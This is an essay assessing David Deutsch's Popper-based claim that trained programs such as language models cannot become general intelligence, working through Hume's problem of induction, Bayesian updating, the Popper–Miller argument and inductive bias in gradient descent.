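# Popper's rejection of induction and the claim that machine learning cannot produce general intelligence

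## The argument and its origin

In 2012 the physicist David Deutsch popularized the claim that no program built by training on data can become a general intelligence, however much data and computing power it is given. He took the main premise from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people never arrive at knowledge by induction, that is, by reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general law. In Popper's view, people instead guess and then look for errors in their guesses. Deutsch and his followers conclude that today's AI systems, including language models, are neither early forms of general intelligence nor steps towards it.

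Deutsch holds that a thinking program must be possible, but that nobody will write one without first understanding how people create new ideas.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters step by step to improve the network's score on a fixed objective. Velthoven and Marcus (2024) defend Deutsch's position in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, and they illustrate training with a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures and run the network on a batch of them. A formula called the loss function penalises wrong answers, and an automatic procedure shifts the parameters so that the network should do a little better next time. After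 many rounds, the engineers test the network on pictures they had kept out of training.

Nobody needs to write labels for text. The engineers hide a word and have the network predict it. In most chatbots, the hidden word is always the next one. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. If that probability was 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, and if an adjustment raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39. Training on trillions of words produces a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

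Developers then usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, and a scorer gives each one a number. The scorer may be another network fitted to people's ratings of earlier answers, or a mechanical check, such as running the model's code against a set of tests. Training adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. People choose the scoring rule in advance, and the model cannot replace it. But the high-scoring answers need not appear in the training text, so this stage looks less like summarising data than the first.

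### Popper and Deutsch

Haggstrom (2017) notes that few people shaped twentieth-century thinking about science as much as the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). Popper is best known for arguing that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. In the usual example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. Popper also denied that another white swan makes the claim even slightly more probable. In his view, a theory can come from anywhere, even a hunch, and is worth keeping if it survives criticism and tests. David Hume had asked how past cases could justify a conclusion about future ones. Popper answered that they cannot, and that science can do without such justification.

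Scientists adopted Popper's idea of falsifiability, which Haggstrom describes as a standard part of how people now think about science. The argument about AI depends on the rest of his theory of knowledge, which has been much less popular. Velthoven and Marcus, who accept that theory, concede that his ideas have been "remarkably unsuccessful" in academia.

David Deutsch works at Oxford and is best known as a founder of quantum computing. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, credits him with the idea of a universal quantum computer and with showing that quantum interference can make it more powerful than an ordinary one. The book extends his views on science and rational thought to many other questions, including whether people will create artificial intelligence and how they would know if they had. Popper himself seems not to have addressed the subject.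 In an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall, published as *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch could not recall Popper saying anything specific about AI.

### The 2012 essay

Deutsch brought the two subjects together in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the digital magazine Aeon. The Guardian ran an abridged version, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) reproduced. The essay starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in any level of detail, whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible. This inference would fail if the brain relied on unknown physics beyond quantum theory, as some have suggested, but Deutsch dismisses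 that idea as implausible. Even if he is right, universality shows only that a suitable program exists, not how to find it, by training or otherwise.

Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI "has made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". Alan Turing had expected in 1950 that people would speak of thinking machines without fear of contradiction by 2000, but Deutsch held that in 2012 nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Deutsch also objected to the name. Researchers had let "AI" cover game players, search engines and chatbots, then added the G for "general" to refer to the original goal, and he thought this left the impression that an AGI would be a smarter sort of chatbot.

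Deutsch thought the problem was a mistaken theory of knowledge. Researchers thought of a mind as a device for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, which he compared to treating infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. The full essay names "inductivism" as one of the misconceptions responsible, in a passage reproduced in *Aeon Magazine* (exde601e, 2014), a blog post of excerpts. Inductivism is the view that people derive knowledge from accumulated observations, or that such observations make it probable. Deutsch's counterexample was the calendar. He had seen years beginning with "19" on thousands of consecutive occasions, without exception, yet he was not surprised when they began with "20", because he understood how calendars work and so expected a change he could not have inferred from those observations.

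The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than the essay implies. A shortage of computing power and data would have produced the same failure, and most of the field favoured that explanation. An early reader in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* also rejected the premise, citing probabilistic graphical models, a family of statistical methods, as a real advance. Deutsch could reply that these were advances in something else, but he would be assuming that progress towards AGI does not come in small pieces, which is part of the dispute.

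A more interesting argument in the Aeon text is that nobody can specify the correct outputs of a program meant to create new explanations. The customer for a temperature-conversion program can list the correct outputs, but anyone who could do the same for a program to produce new explanations of dark matter would already have created the explanations. The same LessWrong reader answered that a program could generate random hypotheses, work out their consequences and keep those that agree with the data, so the only remaining problem is efficiency. Another commenter replied that calling creativity "just search" was correct but unhelpful, since nobody yet knew how to search well at the level of concepts.

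Deutsch seems right that the answers cannot be in the specification. But developers can often write a test for an answer they do not have, and reinforcement learning relies heavily on such tests. The remaining dispute is whether any test fixed in advance could distinguish a good explanation from a formula that happens to fit.

Still, the essay is hopeful about AGI. Deutsch reasoned that because humans have general intelligence and apes do not, the information behind it must lie in the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees, and that perhaps a single idea stands between programmers and success. One LessWrong commenter objected that the difference may only work on top of a great deal that apes already have. In *The Deutsch Files I*, a conversation with Naval after the release of ChatGPT, Deutsch called it the biggest thing that had happened in technology but added that "fundamentally,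 my view is unchanged".

The other main defender is Hall, whose podcast explains Deutsch's ideas. Velthoven and Marcus argue along similar lines, as does Habaraduwa (2024) in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*. The anonymous post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* also makes a similar argument, likening the hope that minds will emerge from larger models to the old belief in spontaneous generation.

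### The argument in five steps

Deutsch has never laid the argument out as a list. Put together from his essays and from Velthoven and Marcus, it goes like this:

1. People create knowledge by conjecture and criticism. Nobody derives it from data.
2. Training is an attempt to derive knowledge from data, or at best a search under a fixed objective.
3. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
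4. So training cannot produce general intelligence.
5. The ability is all or nothing, so a better trained system is no nearer to it than a worse one.

Step 1 covers much more than science. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch applies it to prehistoric people copying one another's way of making fire. To imitate something that complicated, the learner has to guess what the other person is trying to achieve and how each action helps. Most first guesses are wrong, so the learner also needs a way to correct them. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, can choose among existing guesses, but in Deutsch's view it cannot supply a new one. He says the same of language. In an interview with Sana Labs, he rejected what Popper called the bucket theory of the mind, in which one person pours knowledge into another, and said that the receiver has to form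 the conjectures. If children learn to talk this way, a program that acquires language by a very different route is either a counterexample or has not acquired what children have.

The defenders disagree about the first half of step 2, so the two halves need separate treatment. Velthoven and Marcus imagine a classifier whose training pictures nearly always show dogs on grass. It may learn to treat any green background as a sign of a dog, which they call identical to the method of inductivism. Hall titled a 2024 episode of his podcast *Deep learning is not inductive*. The Gradient's *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws* also denies that networks perform induction, arguing that training only makes small corrections to a program that maps inputs to outputs and contains no separate process for finding general principles.

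The second half of the argument does not depend on how that turns out. Deutsch points out that chess programs have improved since Turing's first design in 1948 by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could choose not to win or invent a different game. A thinking being can criticize and replace its objectives like any other ideas, so Deutsch expects that programmers will have to give up the technique of "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it".

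Step 3 is partly a definition. Deutsch uses the term "universal explainer" for an entity that can create any explanation that can be created, and he thinks people are the only ones so far. By 2025 he was putting more weight on motives. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

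Step 4 does not follow from the first three. It also needs the assumption that a process that does not create explanations cannot produce a program that does. Biological evolution challenges this assumption, since natural selection creates no explanations yet produced human brains, which do. Deutsch knows this, and when he considers evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world, he objects that success would involve vast suffering but does not call success impossible.

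Step 5 is a separate claim and the most relevant one for interpreting news about AI. Deutsch also rejects the view that trained systems will turn out to be useful parts of an AGI, which someone who accepts step 4 could still hold. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch told a Cambridge audience that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as a computer program AI is "the opposite of AGI". In the 2012 essay, he compared hoping to reach AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough.

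None of this is a proof, and Deutsch does not offer it as one. When Hall told him that a journalist had quoted him as saying that Popper proves AI cannot be superintelligent, Deutsch disowned the remark, saying that proving anything about AGI is "inherently impossible if we don't have a theory of AGI". This limits his own argument too, because without a theory of how creativity works, it is hard to be confident about which processes could never produce it.

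### Two meanings of AGI

Much of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Deutsch means a program that is a universal explainer, which he holds would therefore be a person with a person's rights. A program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not qualify. In the capability sense, AGI is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, regardless of how it works internally. Most forecasts, company announcements and benchmark results concern AGI in something like the capability sense.

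Capability comes in degrees. On a World Economic Forum podcast, the interviewer asked Benjamin Larsen, who leads the Forum's council on AGI, whether chatbots that can answer almost any question are already general intelligence to some degree. "You could say to some degree it is," Larsen replied. In Deutsch's sense that answer makes no sense, because a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, just as a number is either prime or not. So an engineer who says a new model is closer to AGI because it can do more of an office worker's job, and a follower of Deutsch who replies that it is no closer, may not be contradicting each other.

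The difference is also one of substance, though. Velthoven and Marcus define AGI as artificial intelligence that equals human intelligence, which sounds like the capability sense, and then immediately say that it could create new explanations for anything. That inference is reasonable if equalling human intelligence includes doing the hardest things people do, such as finding a new theory in physics. On Deutsch's account, no system could do all of those things without being a universal explainer. He can therefore accept that trained systems have a great deal of ordinary competence without weakening his argument, but he cannot accept that they create new explanations.

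## Induction and what Popper denied

According to step 1, people create knowledge by conjecture and criticism, and nobody derives it from data. Popper came to this view through the problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1739. In Hume's example, bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, reconstructs Hume's argument premise by premise. Shortened, it goes like this:

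1. To get from "all bread so far has nourished" to "the next loaf will nourish", one has to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. Pure reasoning cannot establish this assumption, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes.
3. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience to unobserved cases already relies on it.
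4. There is no other kind of argument, so nothing justifies the inference.

Premise 2 is why no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white. A black swan could live on a lake nobody has visited without contradicting any of the sightings.

In *The Problem of Induction*, Salmon argues that the past success of generalising from experience cannot justify the method, because that argument uses induction to justify induction. A crystal gazer could equally look into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable, and learn that it is. Salmon also considers a rule that tells people to expect whatever has usually failed to happen. The rule has usually failed, so by its own standard it should succeed next time. Since the same kind of argument supports both induction and its opposite, it cannot justify either.

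Hume's argument also applies to scientific reasoning more sophisticated than counting swans. Newton did not arrive at his law of gravitation by measuring the force between one pair of bodies after another. But as Salmon points out, the law still covers far more than anyone has observed, and Hume's argument applies to any inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises. Hume thought that people make such inferences out of habit and that the habit serves them well, and he did not advise them to stop.

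### Refutation and corroboration

Popper accepted Hume's logic completely. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he builds his alternative to induction on an asymmetry. One statement about the orbit of Mercury can contradict Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but no number of such statements can verify them. Refutation is ordinary deduction. If the calculation from Kepler's laws puts Mercury at a certain place tonight and it is not there, either the laws are false or something else in the calculation is.

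Popper's model of a scientific test was the eclipse expedition of 1919. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced, and if Eddington's photographs had shown no displacement, that would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper contrasted this with the psychologist Alfred Adler. He once described to Adler a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed the experience was now thousand-and-one-fold. If a theory's supporters can make any case fit, even a large number of fitting cases is weak evidence for it.

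Popper called a theory "corroborated" when it had survived serious attempts to refute it. Corroboration describes how a theory has done in past tests, and Popper insisted that it does not make the theory true or even probable. He also separated corroboration from probability because someone who wanted only probable beliefs would do best to claim almost nothing, whereas he wanted scientists to propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. For example, "all swans are white" rules out more than "all Austrian swans are white", which makes it both easier to refute and less probable.

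Refuting a theory is harder in practice than in logic, because someone has to judge whether to trust the observation that contradicts it. Popper knew that observers can be wrong. He noted that most people who dissected hearts before William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood saw what they expected to see. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, gives a better example involving Einstein, Popper's hero. In 1925 the physicist Dayton Miller reported experiments that contradicted special relativity. Einstein agreed that the theory could not survive if others confirmed the results, but he thought there was practically no chance that they would, and said he would happily bet on it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach objected in 1935 that judgements about how far to trust an observation are about probability, so refutation is not purely deductive either.

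Norton raises a similar difficulty about corroboration. For Popper, a successful prediction corroborates a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not know the theory should have expected something else. Popper therefore needs to explain what they should have expected and why. He can answer that they deduced their expectation from an older theory, as astronomers before Einstein would have done, but this does not explain why anyone should have trusted the older theory about a case nobody had yet observed.

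### What "induction is a myth" means

Popper wrote that induction is a myth, "neither a psychological fact, nor a fact of ordinary life", nor a part of scientific procedure. Readers have taken this to mean at least three things: that observations cannot justify a general conclusion, that no mind learns by generalising from repeated observations, and that statistical generalisation does not work. Popper argued for the first two and rejected the third.

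The claim about justification is Hume's, and it is hard to fault if justification means showing that a conclusion is true or likely to be true without assuming anything about the unobserved. However, it applies to every learner. A physicist has no better answer to Hume than a computer program does, so the lack of justification cannot explain why people would be intelligent and trained programs would not. Step 1 therefore depends on the claim about minds.

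Popper's argument for that claim begins with repetition. Hume thought that people come to expect regularities because they have seen similar things happen many times. Popper objected that no two events are exactly alike, so an event repeats another only from some point of view. A learner therefore needs a point of view before it can notice a repetition, and cannot have got its first one from repetitions. Popper cites an experimenter who held a lighted cigarette near some puppies' noses. They sniffed once and fled, and days later they ran from the sight of a rolled piece of white paper. The puppies needed only one experience to learn this, and they themselves had to treat the paper as the same sort of thing as the cigarette.

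Popper argued that observation needs a problem or an interest to direct it. He illustrated this to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. The problem that directs observation comes from expectations the observer already has. Those came from earlier ones, going back to inborn expectations such as a baby's expectation of being fed. Popper counted the expectation of finding regularities among the most important inborn expectations.

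David Miller, a philosopher at Warwick and Popper's co-author, develops the argument further in *Machine Guessing*. He describes an agent whose action has a good result. To learn from this, the agent has to decide what type of action it was and what type of result, and the experience does not settle either question. A child who burns a hand on a stove could draw a conclusion about stoves, black objects, kitchens or Tuesdays. Miller concludes that "induction" does not refer to any definite process, and is at best a label for many unrelated acts of generalising.

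This seems right as an argument against a blank slate, but it less clearly supports everything in step 1. It shows that learning cannot start from data alone, but not that data contribute little once a learner has some standard of similarity. Popper allowed that repetition alone can sometimes produce an unconscious expectation, as when people notice a clock only because it has stopped. Miller accepts that a child's early experiences determine which language it learns, though he says that experience can only eliminate hypotheses and never suggest them. A learner that uses observations to choose among inborn expectations fits Popper's description, but many people would also call this induction.

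Popper's psychological argument affects fewer philosophers than it may seem to. Salmon knew of no philosopher, not even Francis Bacon, who thought that science had developed by patiently collecting facts and generalising from them. Inductivist philosophers mostly asked how well evidence supports an existing hypothesis, wherever it came from. Deutsch, though, directs the argument at AI researchers, who may or may not hold the view it attacks.

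Popper imagined an "induction machine" placed in a simple world of coloured counters, and had no doubt that someone could build one that learned the laws of its world from repetition. In a longer version in his *Realism and the Aim of Science*, balls roll out of a pipe once a second. Steel balls might always arrive in threes, for example, and ten in every hundred of them might be blue. With a magnetic needle, a colour detector and some counting devices, the machine could form hypotheses about such patterns, test them and drop those that failed. Masrani's *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* quotes Popper's comment on the machine: "Nor did I ever say that we cannot successfully use the simple inductive rule". Popper added that the circumstances must be suitable, and that nobody can find out by induction whether they are.

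In Popper's view, the machine succeeds because its makers have already decided what counts as similar and what kinds of law it should look for. A machine-learning program can therefore predict well without refuting Popper, and his argument does not show that such programs must fail.

### The Bayesian alternative

Most defenders of induction gave up on certainty long ago and now argue in terms of probability. Bayesians give each hypothesis h a probability before seeing the evidence e, called the prior, and then revise it by a fixed rule, p(h|e) = p(e|h) × p(h) / p(e). The hypothesis becomes more probable if the evidence is more likely given the hypothesis than it is overall.

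Henderson illustrates this with an urn containing an unknown proportion of white balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If every proportion was equally probable at the start, then after n white balls in N draws the probability that the next ball is white is (n + 1)/(N + 2). After 90 white balls in 100 draws it is 0.89, and after 100 in 100 it is 0.99. The calculation uses only the rules of probability, and the result is a prediction about a draw that has not happened yet.

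Hume's problem remains, because the answer depends on the starting assumptions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of rules in which, for two colours, the probability that the next ball is white is (n + k)/(N + 2k), where k is any positive number. Setting k to 1 gives the rule above. With k at 100, a hundred white balls in a row raise the probability only to 0.67, and with k at a million it barely moves from one half. All of these rules obey the laws of probability, and an observer has to favour some over others before learning anything from the draws.

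Many Bayesians accept this. Colin Howson, whom Henderson cites, held that induction can be justified only relative to suitable starting assumptions, much as deductive logic lets people derive conclusions from their premises but doesn't supply the premises. This view is closer to Popper's than either side usually admits, since a prior plays much the same role as an inborn expectation. The Bayesian account has the advantage that people can use it to work out how much a given piece of evidence should change their minds.

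Scientists seem to want that. Norton notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grades its findings by probability, using "extremely likely" for anything from 95 to 100 percent. Popper could reply that scientists misdescribe their own reasoning, but he would then be explaining away their practice rather than describing it. Norton himself is not a Bayesian. He thinks that no universal rule governs induction, and that particular facts about each field justify the inferences scientists make in it.

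Under the rule for revising probabilities, observing a result that a theory entails always makes the theory more probable, provided the result was uncertain beforehand and the theory had some chance of being true. This seems to refute Popper's rejection of induction. Popper could not dispute the arithmetic, but he questioned whether it had anything to do with induction.

### The Popper–Miller argument

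In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (Nature, 1983) measure the support that evidence e gives a hypothesis h by how much e raises the probability of h, s(h,e) = p(h|e) − p(h). They then split h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not-e", which together imply h. If e is false, "h or e" can only be true if h is true, and if e is true, "h or not-e" can only be true if h is true.

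The supports for the two statements add up to the support for h. Once e is known, "h or e" is certain, so its support is 1 − p(h or e), which is never negative. The other statement is false only if e is true and h is false, so its probability beforehand is 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h|e)). Once e is known, it is true exactly when h is, so its probability becomes p(h|e). The difference is

s(h or not-e, e) = −(1 − p(h|e))(1 − p(e)),

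which is never positive.

For one roll of a fair ten-sided die, let e be "the number is even" and h be "the number is 2 or 4". Then h entails e, p(e) = 0.5, p(h) = 0.2 and p(h|e) = 0.4.

| Statement | True for | Probability before e | Probability after e | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 2, 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| h or e | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| h or not-e | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

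Learning that the number is even doubles the probability of h. But all the gain comes from "h or e", which follows deductively from the evidence. Popper and Miller regard "h or not-e" as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, because it is exactly what one has to add to e to get h and shares no consequences with e except logical truths. The evidence always lowers the probability of that part, unless e was already certain or makes h certain. Induction would have to support what goes beyond the evidence, so they conclude that induction does not exist.

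Nobody disputes the algebra, but *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, a critical survey of the debate, rejects the claim that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Most consequences of h follow only from the two statements together, and many of them plainly go beyond the evidence.

In the urn example, where every proportion is equally probable at the start, let e be "the first ball is white" and h be "the first two balls are white". "The second ball is white" follows from h, but not from e or from "h or not-e" alone. It is the kind of conclusion people mean when they talk about induction, and its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the first ball turns out to be white. The probability of "h or not-e" falls from 5/6 to 2/3, as the theorem requires, but this does not cancel the rise in the probability that the second ball is white.

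Popper and Miller replied in 1987 that their critics had the facts right but that the objection failed, because nobody had shown that evidence can raise the probability of a statement with which it shares no consequence. "The first ball is white" and "the second ball is white" share the consequence that at least one of the two is white. Miller later added that if believers in induction wanted a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence, it was up to them to find one. *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* points out that the reply is true but defends a different and much easier theorem.

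A shared consequence also cannot explain why the probability rises. If either of two fair coin tosses lands heads, it follows that at least one of them is heads, yet the result of the first toss does not change the probability of the second. The urn is different because the first ball is evidence about the urn's contents. Bayesians call this learning from experience, and the theorem does not rule it out. The argument does not prove that induction is impossible, but its failure does not show that anyone has answered Hume.

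### Relying on well-tested theories

A simpler objection has done more damage. Suppose an engineer can design a bridge using well-tested mechanics or an untested rival that agrees with every observation made so far. Nearly everyone would want the engineer to use the tested theory, and Salmon asks what reason Popper can give for this. Saying that "all ravens are black" has survived testing only means that nobody has seen a raven of another colour. That is less informative than a list of the ravens people have seen, and it implies nothing about the next raven. If Popper adds a rule that people should rely on corroborated theories, that rule goes beyond the evidence, so Hume's question applies to it too. Salmon concludes that "modus tollens with corroboration is induction", where modus tollens is the deduction that refutes a theory.

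Norton applies a later version of Salmon's argument to climate policy. Governments that spend heavily because of a forecast need some reason to believe it, and the fact that nobody has yet refuted the theory behind it is a weak reason.

Popper answered that there is nothing irrational in relying on well-tested theories, "for no more rational course of action is open to us". He did not promise that this would work, and in a later passage that Miller discusses, he denied that there can be good reasons to expect a theory to succeed in practice. Miller thinks the critics assume that a rational choice must be justified. On his account, a theory is a guess about how the world is, and the rational part is the criticism that eliminates worse guesses, so the engineer uses the tested mechanics because criticism has not eliminated it.

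Criticism has not eliminated all the rival theories. "Bread nourishes until midnight tonight and poisons people afterwards" has passed every test that "bread nourishes" has passed. A Popperian can dismiss the midnight theory as arbitrary, and Deutsch's account of good explanations is partly an attempt to say what is wrong with such theories. But that reason for preferring one theory to another does not come from the record of tests.

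The blog post *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) defends Popper another way, by treating the existence of regularities as one more conjecture. One commenter replied that if people also assume that past regularities will continue, the conclusion about the next case follows by deduction. The deduction is valid, but the assumption is false as it stands, because many past regularities end. Salmon mentions the electoral precinct that has always voted for the winning presidential candidate. Someone finds such a precinct at every election, but nobody should rely on it to predict the next winner. People need to know which regularities will last, and they can't work that out from a general belief in regularity.

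Popper's answer also resembles Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach agreed that nobody can show that induction will work, but argued that if any method can find lasting regularities, induction will. Henderson reports that Reichenbach compared this to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. Popper said something similar about relying on tested theories, but denied that this involved induction.

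Salmon seems right that relying on tested theories means going beyond the evidence, and Popper seems right that nobody has justified doing so. Miller can accept both points, because he regards the use of any rule of inference as a conjecture. But Salmon says he is discussing how people justify hypotheses, not how they discover them. Even if he is right about justification, Deutsch can still maintain that new explanations come only from conjecture, and the argument about AI depends on that claim.

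## Whether machine learning is induction

Step 2 describes training as an attempt to derive knowledge from data, or at best as a search under a fixed objective. Many people in the field would accept something like the first description. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls machine learning "in essence, automated induction", and Habaraduwa, who sides with Deutsch, also counts deep learning and linear regression as inductive methods. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Popper that induction is a myth. If nothing can perform induction, learning machines do not either, and their success must have some other explanation.

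The blog post *Knowledge Creation and Induction* (2021) raises a difficulty for critics who call machine learning inductive: machine learning exists, but induction, in the blogger's view, does not. A critic could answer that the programs perform a weaker kind of induction that does exist. But Popper accepted that his imaginary induction machine could do this too, so the claim that "induction is a myth" is no reason to expect such programs to fail.

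### Two points and many curves

Suppose an engineer wants a program to predict y from x and has two observations: y is 2 when x is 1, and y is 4 when x is 2. The engineer decides on a formula of the form y = wx, where w is the only parameter, and starts with w at 0.5. The loss is the mean squared error,

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²,

and its slope is 5(w − 2). At w = 0.5 the slope is −7.5, so increasing w lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, multiplies the slope by a step size and moves the parameter that far downhill. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 0.5 to 1.25, then to 1.625 and 1.8125, halving its distance from 2 each time. At x = 3 the finished line predicts 6.

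The curve y = 2^x also passes through both points, and it predicts 8. If the engineer had chosen the formula y = b^x, the same procedure would have found b = 2. The observations don't favour 6 over 8. The program predicts 6 because of its hypothesis space, the set of functions it can represent, which the engineer fixed before training. A third observation, y = 6 at x = 3, would rule out 2^x but leave infinitely many other curves. One of them is 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which agrees with the line at all three points but gives 14 at x = 4, where the line gives 8.

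A larger hypothesis space does not solve the problem. The formula y = wx + v2^x includes both the line and the curve, and it fits the two original points whenever w + 2v = 2. If both parameters start at zero, gradient descent with a small enough step ends at w = 0.4 and v = 0.8, so the prediction at x = 3 is 7.6. If w starts at 0.5 instead, the prediction is 7.2. Researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learning system prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Here the bias comes from the formula, the starting point and the method of descent.

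Neural networks are like the larger formula, because many settings of their parameters fit the training data perfectly and some of those do badly on new cases. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tried to separate the bias of a network's design from that of gradient descent. They drew networks with random parameters and, without training them, kept only those that happened to classify 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens correctly. These networks were right about 83% of the time on new images. Networks trained on the same 16 images by gradient descent averaged 96%, provided they started from parameters of a sensible size. So the design alone favours functions that work on new cases, and gradient descent adds to the effect.

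How much gradient descent improves on guessing seems to depend on the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified model, guessing until something fits the data becomes no better than ignoring the data as the layers get wider, but approaches perfect results as the number of layers grows.

No inductive bias suits every possible world. *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?* (Thornton, 2011) cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that any learning method, averaged over all possible scenarios, predicts unseen cases no better than random guessing. Suppose a learner has seen that the first two of three lamps are on. The third may be on or off, and any rule for predicting it is right in one case and wrong in the other. A rule can do better than chance only if one case is more likely than the other,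 and the learner cannot establish that from the first two lamps alone.

The theorems give equal weight to every conceivable pattern, and most of these look like noise, so they do not imply that learning fails in the actual world. A successful learner must, however, have a bias that suits its surroundings, and Popper said much the same of his induction machine. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) uses his terms to describe the choice of a hypothesis space or a prior as a conjecture that nobody can derive from observations. On this view, the engineer conjectured that y is proportional to x, and training only estimated the constant.

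That description is more accurate for a line than for a large network. The engineer who chose y = wx settled everything except one number. But Peleg and Hein mention an earlier experiment in which an image-recognition network learned random labels without error, so its hypothesis space excluded very little. An engineer who picks such a network for recognising dogs has conjectured almost nothing about dogs. The engineer still conjectures that the functions such networks tend to learn are the useful ones, but that conjecture is about as general as the inborn expectation of regularity that Popper attributed to babies. *Knowledge Creation and Induction* adds that the programmer's contribution cannot count against machine learning as a route to AGI, because a programmer would have to create any AGI.

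### Training as variation and selection

Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, try to reconcile Popper with the success of machine learning. They distinguish two things that people call induction. Baconian induction, named after Francis Bacon, is supposed to reason logically from particular statements to universal ones and to give certainty, or at least justification. Nielson and Elton say it does not exist. Statistical induction, which uses a sample to estimate how common something is, does exist, but it offers no justification and produces useful rules of thumb rather than scientific theories.

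They illustrate its limits with swans. In sixteenth-century Europe, even a properly random sample of swans would have been 100% white, because the black ones were in Australia. To do better, a statistician would have needed a theory that location matters, which no amount of sampling in Europe would have supplied.

Nielson later called this part of the paper the least interesting, since it only settles a question about words. The rest concerns the philosopher Donald Campbell, who extended Popper's account of science to every increase in knowledge. One of Campbell's examples was a paramecium, a single-celled organism, that meets an obstacle. It tries one direction after another until it finds one that is open, and then keeps going that way. Nielson and Elton turn Campbell's theory into a five-step scheme:

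1. Start with a problem.
2. Conjecture one or more solutions.
3. Measure how well each of them works.
4. Over time, keep the better ones.
5. Go back to step 2 until the problem is solved well enough or nothing improves.

The variants need not be random or inherit anything from earlier ones. A program that tries every possibility in order counts as variation and selection, and so does one that uses a rule of thumb to try only the promising ones.

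Nielson and Elton find this scheme twice in deep learning. In the inner loop, the program measures the loss, calculates the slope, uses it to move to parameters that should be better, and repeats until the loss stops falling. In the outer loop, the program tries different settings, such as another step size, and runs the inner loop again for each. They regard both loops as trial and error, one nested inside the other, much as ideas evolve inside minds that biological evolution produced.

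Nielson and Elton also looked for exceptions to Campbell's claim that knowledge grows only through variation and selection. Their best exception is linear regression. In the two-point example, the engineer can find w without trials by dividing the sum of the products of x and y by the sum of the squares of x, which gives (2 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 2. Statisticians call the general version of this calculation the normal equations. It becomes unmanageable for large problems, which is why people often use gradient descent instead. Nielson and Elton conclude that Campbell may have been wrong, and that one advantage of variation and selection is that it makes large problems tractable.

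Vaden Masrani, a critical rationalist who works in machine learning, criticized the paper in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*. He thinks there was nothing to reconcile, because a program that looks for patterns in a carefully chosen dataset does not need its observations to entail a general law. Expecting Susan to be late for work because she has been late before is reasonable, although her past lateness clearly doesn't prove that she will be late again. Masrani therefore accepts calling machine learning inductive. He sees it as a tool that finds patterns and does not create theories.

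He also objects that the five steps are a metaphor and not an algorithm. Anyone who implemented them would produce one of the algorithms they are meant to generalise, and nobody can program "start with a problem" in Python. The scheme also seems to fit everything. Nielson and Elton had offered the naive Bayes classifier as another exception. It calculates how probable each class is from how often its features occur in the training data. Masrani rewrote it to fit the five steps, with the possible classes as the conjectures and the most probable class as the one that survives. He added that Nielson and Elton use "knowledge-creation" to mean whatever improvement the process brings about, so most AI algorithms create knowledge by definition.

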